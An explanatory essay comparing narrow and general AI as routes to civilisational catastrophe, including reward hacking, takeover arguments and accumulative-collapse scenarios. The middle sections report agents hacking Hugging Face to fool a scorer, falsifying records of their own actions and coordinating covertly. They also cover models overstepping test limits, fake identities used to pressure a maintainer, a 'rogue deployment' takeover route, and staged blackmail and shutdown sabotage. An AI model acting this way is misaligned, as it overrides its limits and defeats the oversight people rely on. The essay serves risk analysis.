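# Narrow and general AI as sources of civilisational risk

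## What narrow AI, general AI and misalignment mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks which normally need human intelligence, such as recognising a face, translating a sentence or writing a program. People have worried for decades that it might do lasting damage to civilisation. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces this worry from Alan Turing, who warned in 1950 that machines might eventually take control, through Norbert Wiener, who cautioned in 1960 against giving machines purposes at odds with human ones, to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who treated the danger systematically in his work from 2002 onwards.

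Researchers disagree about which AI systems are most worrying. Some fear a sudden loss of control to very capable general systems. Others argue that limited systems already used in news feeds, benefit offices and markets can weaken institutions until a society can no longer cope with its other problems. Still others expect humans to lose influence gradually as AI takes over their roles in the economy and government, and some consider the harms serious but correctable. Some of this disagreement arises because "narrow", "general" and "misaligned" each have more than one meaning in the literature, and it goes away once everyone uses the same definitions.

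### Narrow and general systems

A narrow AI system is built or trained for one kind of task. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, gives the examples of ranking web search results, classifying animal species and playing chess. A general system can do many kinds of task, including some it wasn't specifically built for. A familiar example is the large language model behind a chatbot, which learns from huge quantities of text and can then answer questions, translate and write code.

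The difference between narrow and general AI is a matter of degree. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes a scale from level 1, mastery of a single task, to level 5, mastery of the whole range of human cognitive tasks. It places AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, at level 1, a Waymo self-driving car at level 2, because driving combines several related tasks, and the early chatbot ChatGPT-3.5 at level 3. The two-way division is good enough for most arguments about civilisational risk, since a tool that scores benefit claims and a language model that can write software are far apart on any such scale.

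People can easily confuse generality with how good a system is at its task, how far it acts without supervision, or how widely it is used.

The difference between skill and generality is clearest in science. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) score performance and generality separately in *Position*, a proposal for grading progress towards human-level AI. They give AlphaFold their top performance grade, "superhuman", because it predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino-acid sequence better than the world's leading scientists can, but that is the only task it does. The chatbots of 2023 could discuss almost anything, but on most tasks they did little better than an unskilled person.

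Autonomy, the freedom to act without supervision, is distinct from both generality and capability. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate the Waymo car two levels more autonomous than ChatGPT-3.5 and one level less general. Morris and colleagues treat autonomy as partly a choice, because a more capable model makes more independence possible but its operators can still keep a person in charge of every step.

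The scale of deployment also depends on the operator. A search-ranking system only puts pages in order, but on a popular search engine it does so many millions of times a day. A flaw in it affects far more people than a flaw in a much more capable program with a hundred users.

Conversely, an insurer can use a general language model only to sort incoming letters into claims and complaints. The result looks like a narrow system from outside, but the model could send an email if it were given access, whereas a chess program could not send one at all. Access can change, by decision or by accident, so it makes sense to still count the model as general.

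In December 2026 the strongest models are general and work as agents, carrying out long tasks under little supervision with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Specialised ranking and scoring tools, an older kind of system, still make a vast number of routine decisions, such as which post appears first or which card payment looks fraudulent.

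### Misalignment and the proxy problem

A system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its designers, its users or the people it affects want, and nobody intends the resulting harm. "Pursues" here means only that code or training pushes the system's outputs towards some target, whether or not the system has wishes or awareness.

Misalignment usually comes from using a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure. Suppose a hospital wants to offer extra care to the patients who need it most. Need is hard to measure, so the software ranks patients by what their care cost last year. Patient A is very ill, lives far from a clinic and cost $2,000. Patient B is moderately ill, sees a doctor often and cost $9,000. The software calculates correctly and follows its designers' instructions, but it ranks B above A, who is sicker.

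The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives the problem a formal shape. Let R be the true objective, the score that would rank outputs as the developers really want, and let P be the proxy that training uses in its place. For an input x and an output y, the proxy gap is

Δ(x, y) = R(x, y) − P(x, y).

The size of the gap matters less than whether it changes the order of outcomes. If spending understated every patient's need by the same amount, the hospital's ranking would still be correct. The proxy is a problem when it puts two outcomes in the wrong order, as it does with A and B.

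Early in training, the proxy score and real quality tend to rise together. With more optimisation, the system finds unusual outputs that score well because of superficial features, and the proxy score keeps rising while real quality falls. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) accept that most known cases of reward hacking have been benign, but prove that, under stated conditions, the harm becomes catastrophic as capability grows. They compare a robot whose untrained neural network knows nothing about the world or what people want, and which falls over and lies there harmlessly, with a superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary goal. The second robot understands the world very well and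 may rearrange it into something nobody would recognise. They set a safety threshold between the two robots' levels of performance and count anything below it as a catastrophe. A sufficiently capable agent with a fixed proxy objective, which rewards outcomes regardless of how the agent reaches them, falls below the threshold unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people value. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still yields useful work.

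One illustration is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and earns reward for preventing outages and passing periodic tests. The danger comes from a skilled agent, because an incompetent one would struggle to get a single change accepted, let alone do serious harm.

The proof concerns an idealised agent that knows its environment and picks the best available policy, so it cannot show how capable a real system must be before it becomes dangerous. The model also has no separate term for generality. A ranker that can only reorder a list has few policies to choose from, which is a reason to expect each of its decisions to do less harm, but its total harm depends on how many people it reaches and for how long.

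### Error, misuse and structural harm

AI can also do damage without being misaligned, and the remedies differ. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that runs a power grid and causes a blackout by overloading a transmission line, because it had no information that the line needed maintenance. This is an ordinary error, since the agent had the right goal. A rough test for telling error from misalignment is whether a more capable system would do less damage. Greater capability tends to fix errors, but it makes a system with the wrong goal more damaging because the system pursues that goal more effectively.

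Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, and the system may be doing exactly what that person wants. For example, a hacker might use a model to help attack critical infrastructure.

Structural harm is damage from the way a technology changes people's incentives. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued for the category because discussions of accidents and misuse tend to consider only the last step in the causal chain. Their example is the European railway network before 1914. Interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, and on one reading, which historians still dispute, this helped to cause and widen the First World War. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. In a structural case, changing the behaviour of any one person or system would barely change the risk.

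Real cases mix these causes. When a self-driving Uber car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, and an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. A feed that ranks posts by predicted clicks and comments may likewise involve both misalignment and structural causes, because that measure is a poor proxy and competition for attention discourages any single company from giving it up.

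Definitions of "misalignment" vary, which affects whether narrow systems count as misaligned. Shah and colleagues use the word only when an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, although they read "knowingly" broadly enough to include a learned bias. Much of the harm from scoring tools would then count as mistakes or structural risk. Bengio and colleagues use the word more widely, for behaviour that conflicts with human intentions or values, possibly those of society as a whole. The hospital's software is misaligned in this wider sense, which is what people mean when they call narrow systems misaligned. Misalignment in this sense is easy to find, and finding it in a hospital is poor evidence that a general agent would deceive its operators.

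### From institutional damage to extinction

The least severe harm discussed here is institutional damage, a lasting loss of an institution's ability to do its job or keep the public's trust. A welfare office suffers this damage if false accusations of fraud leave people afraid to claim benefits they are legally entitled to. A recoverable catastrophe is far worse. It causes death or ruin on a civilisational scale, but the survivors keep or rebuild a working society.

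*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides the irreversible outcomes beyond this into three kinds. In an irreversible collapse, some people may survive, but humanity permanently loses the capacity for a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, humanity loses meaningful influence over its long-term course and any realistic means of regaining it, though people may still be materially prosperous. In extinction, no humans remain.

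Only these three are existential catastrophes. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential risk as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Under this definition, a world of comfortable but powerless people can belong in the same category as a world with no people. Disempowerment could also come about without any disaster, so the less severe outcomes need not happen first.

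Each more severe level of harm needs its own argument. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that financial collapse, a regional war or even an unprecedented global disaster would not automatically kill everyone, because people live far apart, in different circumstances, and some can adapt. Proof that an algorithm wrecked a public agency is therefore weak evidence that AI could cause human extinction.

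Ord's idea of a risk factor connects lesser harms with existential catastrophe. A risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely or harder to prevent without being one itself. The standard example is a war between great powers. Humanity might well survive such a war, but it could push governments to use nuclear or biological weapons and to develop worse ones. A factor's weight is how much total existential risk would fall without it. To take invented figures, if the risk this century were 10 per cent but would be 8 per cent without great-power war, such war would account for two percentage points. Epidemiologists reason about smoking in the same way, since much disease would disappear without it even though smoking is not itself a disease. These shares can overlap, so adding them up would count some of the risk twice. For example, if false information helped to start a nuclear war,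 removing either the false information or the conflict behind the war might have prevented the catastrophe.

### Why "narrow" does not mean "slow"

Narrow and general AI systems could each cause harm either slowly or suddenly. Much of the debate nonetheless treats narrow systems and slow harm as one idea, and general systems and sudden harm as another.

| | Sudden | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | Software that tracks submarines and missiles leads a nuclear power to fear for its deterrent, and it strikes first in a crisis. | Ranking, surveillance and scoring tools wear down trust and public bodies for years, until a war or pandemic finds a society unable to respond. |
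| **General** | A very capable agent with a misspecified goal seizes the resources it needs and stops people from shutting it down. | Firms and governments hand over one decision after another to AI, until people have no realistic way to take them back. |

The submarine scenario adapts one from Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who leave open how plausible it is. Deterrence depends on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, so a state that doubts its missiles would survive has a reason to escalate early, even if its aims are purely defensive. Software that can only track submarines could create that doubt. The slow scenario for narrow systems follows Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's suggestion that AI already in use may act as a risk factor.

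For the slow scenario with general systems, Sienicki and Sienicki add that delegation alone is not disempowerment. People who can still overrule or replace a system have kept their influence, however much work they have handed to it.

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two pathways to existential catastrophe. On the decisive pathway, one abrupt event causes the catastrophe. On the accumulative pathway, smaller disruptions wear down a society's resilience, its ability to absorb a shock and recover, until some shock causes collapse. The build-up is slow, but the collapse could be quick. The decisive pathway usually involves a general system, but Kasirzadeh allows that a narrow one with extreme capabilities could take its place. Showing that a general system is unlikely to seize control would therefore not establish that narrow systems are eroding society, and evidence of slow erosion would not settle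 whether some other narrow system could cause a catastrophe abruptly.

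## The case that takeover by general AI is the main danger

On the decisive pathway, a very capable general system takes control from people and keeps it. Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, defined such a takeover in a November 2026 lecture (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). AI systems would pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth as humans do today. Anyone who tried to stop them, even a US president, would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks many people could well die during the transition or soon after. Even if nobody died, he would consider it the end of human self-determination.

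People who consider takeover by general AI the main danger usually accept that narrower systems also do harm. They rank takeover higher because they think humanity would get no second chance. Kasirzadeh notes that Bostrom's account of their reasoning built on informal writing by Eliezer Yudkowsky.

### The argument in four steps

1. A system's intelligence does not settle what its goals are. Bostrom's name for this is the orthogonality thesis: almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, good or bad. If that is right, developers cannot expect a system to become kinder as it becomes cleverer. They have to give it the right goals, and the proxy problem makes that difficult.

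2. Most goals make it useful to have resources and to keep running. This is the thesis of instrumental convergence. In Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, a superintelligent system has the single goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It may kill people to stop them from switching it off, or use their bodies as raw material, although it has nothing against them. A similar story, attributed to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, has an AI seize the Earth's resources to build supercomputers because someone asked it to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers.

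3. A system that can plan across many domains can resist correction. It can foresee that its operators will shut it down if they discover what it is doing, and it may have the skills to mislead them, copy itself elsewhere or find human allies. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compares human supervision of such a system to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult.

4. The failure may be permanent. After a plane crash, investigators find the fault and engineers fix the next plane. After a successful takeover, the people who would do the fixing no longer have the power to do it.

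In a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, Ord defines an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event rather than a combination of events that is bad in sum, and says a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". This definition explains why people who see takeover as the main danger look for a point of no return. But it is partly a choice about words, and it gives no reason to think that a slow decline is less likely to reach such a point than a sudden seizure of power.

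The first two steps also support weaker conclusions than people sometimes draw from them. Orthogonality means that a highly intelligent system could have terrible goals, but it doesn't establish how often training would produce one. Instrumental convergence depends on circumstances. For example, a program that translates a sentence in half a second gains nothing from staying on afterwards. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that control over resources could help a system achieve another objective, but they say this depends on the system and its constraints, and that not every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention. The argument is most convincing for agents with long, open-ended tasks and many possible ways of completing them, which AI companies are increasingly building.

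### Why holders set narrow systems apart

A feed ranker may make its users angrier and worse informed for ten years, but all it can do is put posts in order. It does not anticipate being switched off, and it does not order posts to prevent that. If the company's managers decide to replace it, engineers can do so that afternoon. The obstacles are human ones, such as the company's wish to keep the revenue it brings in. A general agent with a long task is different because it may be able to work out that a shutdown would stop it from finishing, and act to prevent one.

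People who see takeover as the main danger distinguish the two kinds of system by whether humans keep the chance to fix a mistake. The amount of harm so far matters less to them. Someone can believe that feed rankers have hurt far more people than rogue agents have and still, without contradiction, rank takeover as the greater danger. Hinton made this distinction in a 2023 interview that Kasirzadeh cites, saying that his worries were different from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not regard as "existentially serious".

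The distinction is less clear in practice. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a system can be hard to control without outdoing humans at everything, if it runs at a large scale or feeds into important decisions. A society may also fail to fix a problem even when it has the chance. If it can no longer notice that its tools are harming it, being able to switch them off is of little use.

### The agent incidents of 2026

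For decades this case rested mainly on thought experiments. In 2026 its proponents could also point to real events. The largest took place in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three outside researchers found in six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

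METR concluded that the agents could already produce the answers to the test and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, in the hope of fooling it. They wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, and many had no honest way to pass because flaws in the test made their tasks impossible. Early coverage, including a report by The Decoder, had said the motive was to steal the answers. METR looked at the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, 66 wanted shared infrastructure or login credentials and 21 wanted to help their peers. These motives overlap, and the researchers had no time to check in detail how an AI system had sorted them. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was unethical and outside their assigned tasks.

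The findings on concealment are mixed. In small tests that were easy to spot, at least a fifth of the agents showed interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent succeeded in places. In the cases METR saw, the agents' stated aim was always to trick the automated scorer rather than a person. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary by one of the researchers, likewise finds that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". In a typical example of the worst cases, an agent submitted malicious code under a misleading description.

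This is only partly reassuring, because a false record misleads whoever reads it, and METR could not rule out that it had missed subtler tampering. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that the researchers' search also found between three and six agents that briefly considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

The other main set of incidents involved Claude, Anthropic's family of models. In four cases, Claude models gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In July 2026 Anthropic described the first three cases as closer to operational failures, since the models kept referring to the real internet as simulated. In September it assessed all four and concluded that they involved two kinds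 of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which the models explained away evidence that the targets were real, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

Anthropic tested this by re-running Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious case, from various points in the incident with altered evidence about whether the systems were real. Stronger evidence that they were made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model had stopped on its own during its incident once it realised its target was real, but it carried on in most re-runs.

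In each of the four cases, a single copy of Claude was working on the exercise it had been given. Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the task and no attempt to hide evidence or evade oversight. But oversight could still have failed. New monitors that Anthropic later tested, which read a model's reasoning, would have missed the incident because Mythos 5's insistence that everything was simulated misled them too.

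The finding about concealment covers only those four cases. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that in a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, agents tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake online identities to pressure its maintainer. Willison (2026) quotes the institute's count of 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts, with no known harm.

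Christiano used this British case as an example at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), in Forbes Australia, quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and meaningful risk even in the next six to twelve months. His explanation begins with reward hacking, which he expects to get worse as models become more capable.

According to Wells, Christiano also said the events of the previous few months were roughly what he would expect to see shortly before something very bad. Christiano knows the technology well and has recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. But his forecast is based on these same incidents, so it should not count as separate evidence.

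### How many things have to go wrong

One objection is that a takeover needs many conditions to hold at once. Holders often expect it to be fast, an idea that goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, breaks the fast version into six conditions, where "fast" means between a few minutes and a couple of weeks:

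1. A superintelligent agent exists.
2. It either has the knowledge it needs already or has to acquire it.
3. If it has to acquire that knowledge, it does so quickly.
4. It quickly turns the knowledge into control over something that could cause a catastrophe.
5. The knowledge and control together make it capable of causing one.
6. It misuses that capability, and does so quickly.

A chain like this can be weaker than it looks. As an invented example, suppose four of the links are uncertain and each has a 70 per cent chance of holding if the earlier ones hold. The whole chain then has about a 24 per cent chance of holding.

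Luuk's main doubt concerns the speed at which an agent can learn new things about the physical world. In his model, an agent searches for discoveries by choosing which idea to test next. With probability β, which represents its intelligence, it picks the best idea available. Otherwise it picks at random from a pool in which a fraction r of the ideas are useful. The chance that its next test is useful is

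π(β) = β + (1 − β)r.

If one idea in ten is useful, an agent with intelligence β = 0.9 succeeds on 91 per cent of its tests and an agent with β = 0.1 on 19 per cent, so the more intelligent agent makes discoveries nearly five times as fast. As useful ideas become rarer, its advantage grows towards a factor of nine, the ratio of the two intelligence levels, but never exceeds it. Intelligence also doesn't shorten each test, so a cell culture that takes a month to grow delays every agent by a month. In Luuk's simulations, even an agent that always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time in a physical setting, where each test was a hundred times slower, against 9.4 in a digital one.

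Requiring permission for important steps slowed the cleverer agent further. In the digital setting, its advantage over an ordinary agent fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. These figures depend on the assumption that intelligence affects only the choice of what to test. A good scientist can also design quicker or more informative experiments, but the model leaves this out.

Holders of this view can reply that one success may satisfy several of the conditions. In the essay that Platformer quotes, Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers, describes a route to takeover that starts inside an AI company. Agents first set up a "rogue deployment", copies of themselves that keep running on the company's computers without its knowledge. They then bring newer, more capable models into the group and weaken the company's security and monitoring. The rogue deployment would give the agents access and staying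 power, and would also weaken the safeguards meant to catch them.

Luuk's own analysis partly supports this reply. He accepts that the brakes are weaker in purely digital domains, and an AI company's servers are one. He also allows for a case in which a system able to cause a catastrophe already exists and is protected only by a thin layer of authorisation, so the agent would not need to discover anything new. His conditions also describe a fast takeover, but a patient agent could take months or years, although that would give people longer to notice.

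These replies work well for the early stages of a takeover but less well for the last one. Christiano's definition requires the ability to defeat an army, and taking over a company's servers falls far short of that. Cotra calls it plausible that a rogue deployment could spiral into a takeover, but the steps in the quoted scenario all take place inside the company. Luuk's delays matter most in the later steps, which take place in the physical world.

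### Recklessness or a bid for power

The other objection is that the agents of 2026 were trying to pass tests. None of the investigators found an agent seeking lasting power. Claude stayed within its exercises, and the agents at Hugging Face were trying to get a good score. Some of them gave up their chance of passing, or ended their runs, to gather information for the others, which would be surprising if they valued their own survival. When Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, the agents whose reasoning METR quotes did little about it. One considered making itself a new credential but decided to wait, and another told the rest that the route was closed.

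People who hold this view reply that their argument never required AI to want power. Instrumental convergence predicts that agents will seek access and resources to complete whatever task they have, and two-thirds of the agents in METR's sample sought infrastructure or credentials. If wanting to pass a test was enough to make hundreds of agents break into a company, a larger goal might lead agents to seize more. *Import AI 471* (Clark 2026) also quotes Cotra's observation that agents often wanted to make the group more capable even when this did nothing for their own task, which is harder to describe as narrow pursuit of a score.

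The self-sacrifice fits this reading too, because the group's project outlasted the individual agents. Agents nearing the end of their runs passed their findings on to others. OpenAI had erased an earlier message board on 6 July, and within two days new agents had built another. Deleting the old board did not solve the problem, even though the new agents had only just started running and were not defending it.

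In the essay quoted by Platformer, Cotra concludes that the attack felt more than halfway to a complete takeover. This is one investigator's judgement of how far the agents had progressed, not a probability. It depends on the expectation that the next generation of agents will be more ambitious and more deceptive by a similar margin.

The evidence so far supports the middle of the four-step argument better than its end. Capable agents do acquire access they were never given, and they will override limits they appear to understand. Some models have also resisted removal in staged experiments. In 2025 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 and other models would blackmail fictional staff to avoid being replaced, and Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism. In the real incidents of 2026, by contrast, investigators reported no agent defending its position against people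 trying to remove it, and people regained control once they noticed. But 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* dates OpenAI's discovery of the Hugging Face attack to 19 July, about a week after the break-in. A different group of agents, which had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own computing clusters, prompted the discovery.

METR's inquiry covered events only up to 13 July and did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Platformer, argues that the public evidence does not rule out a lasting rogue deployment at OpenAI after that date. He doubts there was one, however, because he thinks its effects would be obvious by now.

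Anthropic's later tests give some reason to think training can reduce the behaviour. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. But the newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that the setting was simulated, so the result is weak evidence about how they would act if they knew the target was real.

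## The case that harms from limited systems can add up to collapse

A society could also collapse without anyone, human or machine, seizing control of it. Some researchers think AI already in use could leave institutions too weak to handle a war, pandemic or cyberattack that a healthier society would survive. Their argument doesn't require a superintelligent system, and its main proponents accept that takeover is also a danger.

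### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

The reasoning is older than today's chatbots. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, argued that researchers on human extinction concentrated on spectacular causes, such as superintelligence or nuclear war, and neglected the condition of the society that would face them. They adapted a formula from disaster studies:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

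A hazard is an outside source of danger, such as an earthquake. A vulnerability is a weakness in human systems, such as badly built houses. Exposure is whatever brings the two together, such as building those houses in an earthquake zone.

Greater vulnerability can raise the risk of collapse even when the hazard itself is no worse. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 10 per cent chance of an extremely severe pandemic this century, that everyone would be exposed to it, and that if it happened there would be a 2 per cent chance of governments responding so badly that civilisation never recovered. The risk of unrecoverable collapse is then 0.2 per cent. If distrust and false information raise the chance of a failed response to 3 per cent, that risk rises to 0.3 per cent.

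Liu and colleagues use their formula mainly to sort causes and put no numbers into it. Some vulnerabilities come with being human, such as the need for food and air. Others come from omission, such as the lack of a warning system for supervolcanoes, or from negligence, such as security flaws in computer chips used worldwide. Governments keep some on purpose, as when an intelligence service hides a software flaw to exploit later. Law and policy can do a lot about all of these except the need for air.

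Under the formula, a modest hazard can also cause a catastrophe if the society it hits is fragile enough. Liu and colleagues still think that even a fragile society needs a trigger to collapse. They suggest that unemployment, automated cyberattacks and computer-generated propaganda could damage international cooperation so badly that governments fail to deal with unrelated dangers, such as climate change or engineered viruses.

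### Seven links from existing AI to catastrophe

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen developed this idea for AI in much more detail. They looked for ways that AI systems existing or close to deployment in 2022 could lead to dangers researchers had already identified, including nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and unaligned general AI. Their diagram of these routes contains seven kinds of causal link.

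Two of the links, an arms race and a great-power war, start with tension between states. A government that fears losing an AI race may tolerate weaker safety checks, which makes a later general system more dangerous. It may also neglect other threats while it tries to catch up. The same tension could cause a great-power war, the standard example of a risk factor. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen treat AI hacking tools as part of this tension because they may favour attackers over defenders and make rivals more nervous.

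Malicious use is more direct. Someone could use AI to help design a pathogen, or to target a disinformation campaign on social media.

The emissions link is that generating electricity for AI training contributes to climate change. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite an estimate that training one language model released 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide, as much as 125 return flights between New York and Beijing. That amount is trivial for the climate, so the link depends on the growth of the whole technology industry, which produced 3 to 3.6 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions in 2020, according to another estimate they cite.

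Surveillance could help a repressive government stay in power indefinitely. If such a regime became stable and global, it would be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition, even without a war or pandemic.

Corporate lobbying matters because AI has helped make a few companies rich enough to resist governments. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. Companies with this much influence could block laws that a society needs to deal with serious risks.

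The remaining link is a change in collective behaviour. Search engines and social media depend on advertising revenue, so companies train their ranking systems to maximise measures such as engagement and time spent on the platform. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that this promotes emotional and often angry content, which increases polarisation and helps false claims to spread. Politicians in a polarised country find it harder to compromise on difficult laws. Misinformed citizens may refuse vaccines in a pandemic or oppose action on climate change. The evidence on how much ranking systems contribute to polarisation and misinformation is disputed.

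The diagram shows that these routes are conceivable, but not how likely they are. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tentatively judge tension between states the most important effect, because it affects five of the six sources of risk they consider, but they call such comparisons "speculative at best". They also deliberately leave out most of AI's benefits. An AI system that speeds up vaccine design, for example, would reduce the danger from pandemics. Their paper therefore gives reasons to think existing AI adds to some risks, but it can't establish that AI increases existential risk overall.

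### How small disruptions could combine

The seven links are mostly parallel. Kasirzadeh adds an account of the accumulative pathway, on which different harms could make each other worse until a shock causes a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this build-up to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

The account borrows from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complicated whole affect one another. It has four stages:

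1. Perturbation. Something small goes wrong, such as a software bug in one AI model or an error by a trading program.
2. Propagation. The effects spread along existing connections. Other trading programs react to the error, or other models take in the faulty output as data.
3. Amplification. Each failure makes the next one worse. When one power station fails, for example, its load shifts to others, which may then fail too.
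4. Critical transition. Beyond some threshold, a small further disturbance causes a sudden change in the whole system, as when a glass under growing pressure finally shatters.

Kasirzadeh applies these stages to the economy, politics and the military, which are connected. For instance, a government might respond to unrest over lost jobs with more surveillance, which might provoke more unrest. In this account, many different AI systems each disturb their own part of society, whereas in the takeover story a single superintelligence reaches into every part. The damage builds up where the parts meet, and society becomes less able to correct itself as it does.

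### The perfect storm of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates how this could happen with a scenario set in 2040, called the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement.

By then, AI assistants and agents run much of daily life. Personalised propaganda and faked video have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices and link them into networks that can attack power grids. Small private laboratories use AI to create deadlier pathogens. Democracies as well as dictatorships watch their citizens constantly, so people censor themselves and trust their governments less. AI profiling also singles out some groups for unfair scrutiny. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent own over 70 per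 cent of the world's wealth. The United States and China lead separate economic blocs, and trading algorithms make markets unstable.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash already fragile financial markets, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to cooperate on restoring order. Small faults in the AI systems that support hospitals and communications become serious under the strain. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

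The scenario explains well why a shock might do more damage in 2040 than it would today. Each background harm removes something people would need in the emergency, such as reliable news or money in reserve. The scenario is less convincing about why the damage would be permanent. It ends in worldwide dysfunction and war, with irreversible collapse as a possibility, but doesn't explain what would stop the survivors from rebuilding. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, also objects that all the feedback in the story makes things worse, although Kasirzadeh's sketch of the general pathway does include partial recoveries.

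### Would the collapse be permanent, and could anyone see it coming?

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without causing human extinction or permanent ruin. She replies that no earlier civilisation was as tightly connected as the modern world. COVID-19 began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains around the world.

The world's close connections are a good reason to expect a modern collapse to spread further than earlier ones did, but a weak reason to expect it to be permanent. Bengio and colleagues divide resilience into resisting a shock, absorbing it, recovering from it and adapting afterwards. Close connections help to explain why the world might fail to resist or absorb a shock. But an existential catastrophe also requires that the world never recover, and it largely recovered from the economic disruption of COVID-19.

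Liu and colleagues offer a somewhat better argument. They point out that civilisations which once developed separately have now merged, so causes that used to bring down one might bring down all of them, leaving no intact neighbour to send help or preserve knowledge. Even so, a permanent collapse would need some lasting obstacle to rebuilding, such as a ruined climate. History can't prove that the world is safe, however. Sienicki and Sienicki note that institutions' adaptation to past dangers shows that improvement is possible, but not that it will be adequate or arrive in time.

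Critics might also call the accumulative model too complex to use, because nobody can track how so many small disruptions combine. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity an advantage. She argues that it reflects how societies work and points to things worth monitoring, such as thresholds, compounding effects and early signs of instability.

That reply only half succeeds, because a realistic model may still predict nothing. If every bad year counts as erosion and every good year as a temporary recovery, no evidence could count against the hypothesis. Kasirzadeh leaves setting the thresholds to later work and lists early-warning signs among the open questions. *Below the Surface* (2026), which applies ideas about resilience from engineering and ecology to scientific research, cautions that the warning signs known from those fields "may not exist, or may not be detectable" in societies.

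Kasirzadeh also calls for simulations to test the idea. The mathematical model in *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) is a small example of what they might contain. It tracks adaptive capacity, roughly the ability to cope when the kind of problem changes. Exploration builds this capacity, so AI assistance that replaces exploration slows its growth. As long as AI use stays below a critical level, capacity has two stable values, one high and one zero, with a threshold between them. If capacity drops below the threshold, it declines towards zero, even though the high value is still possible in principle.

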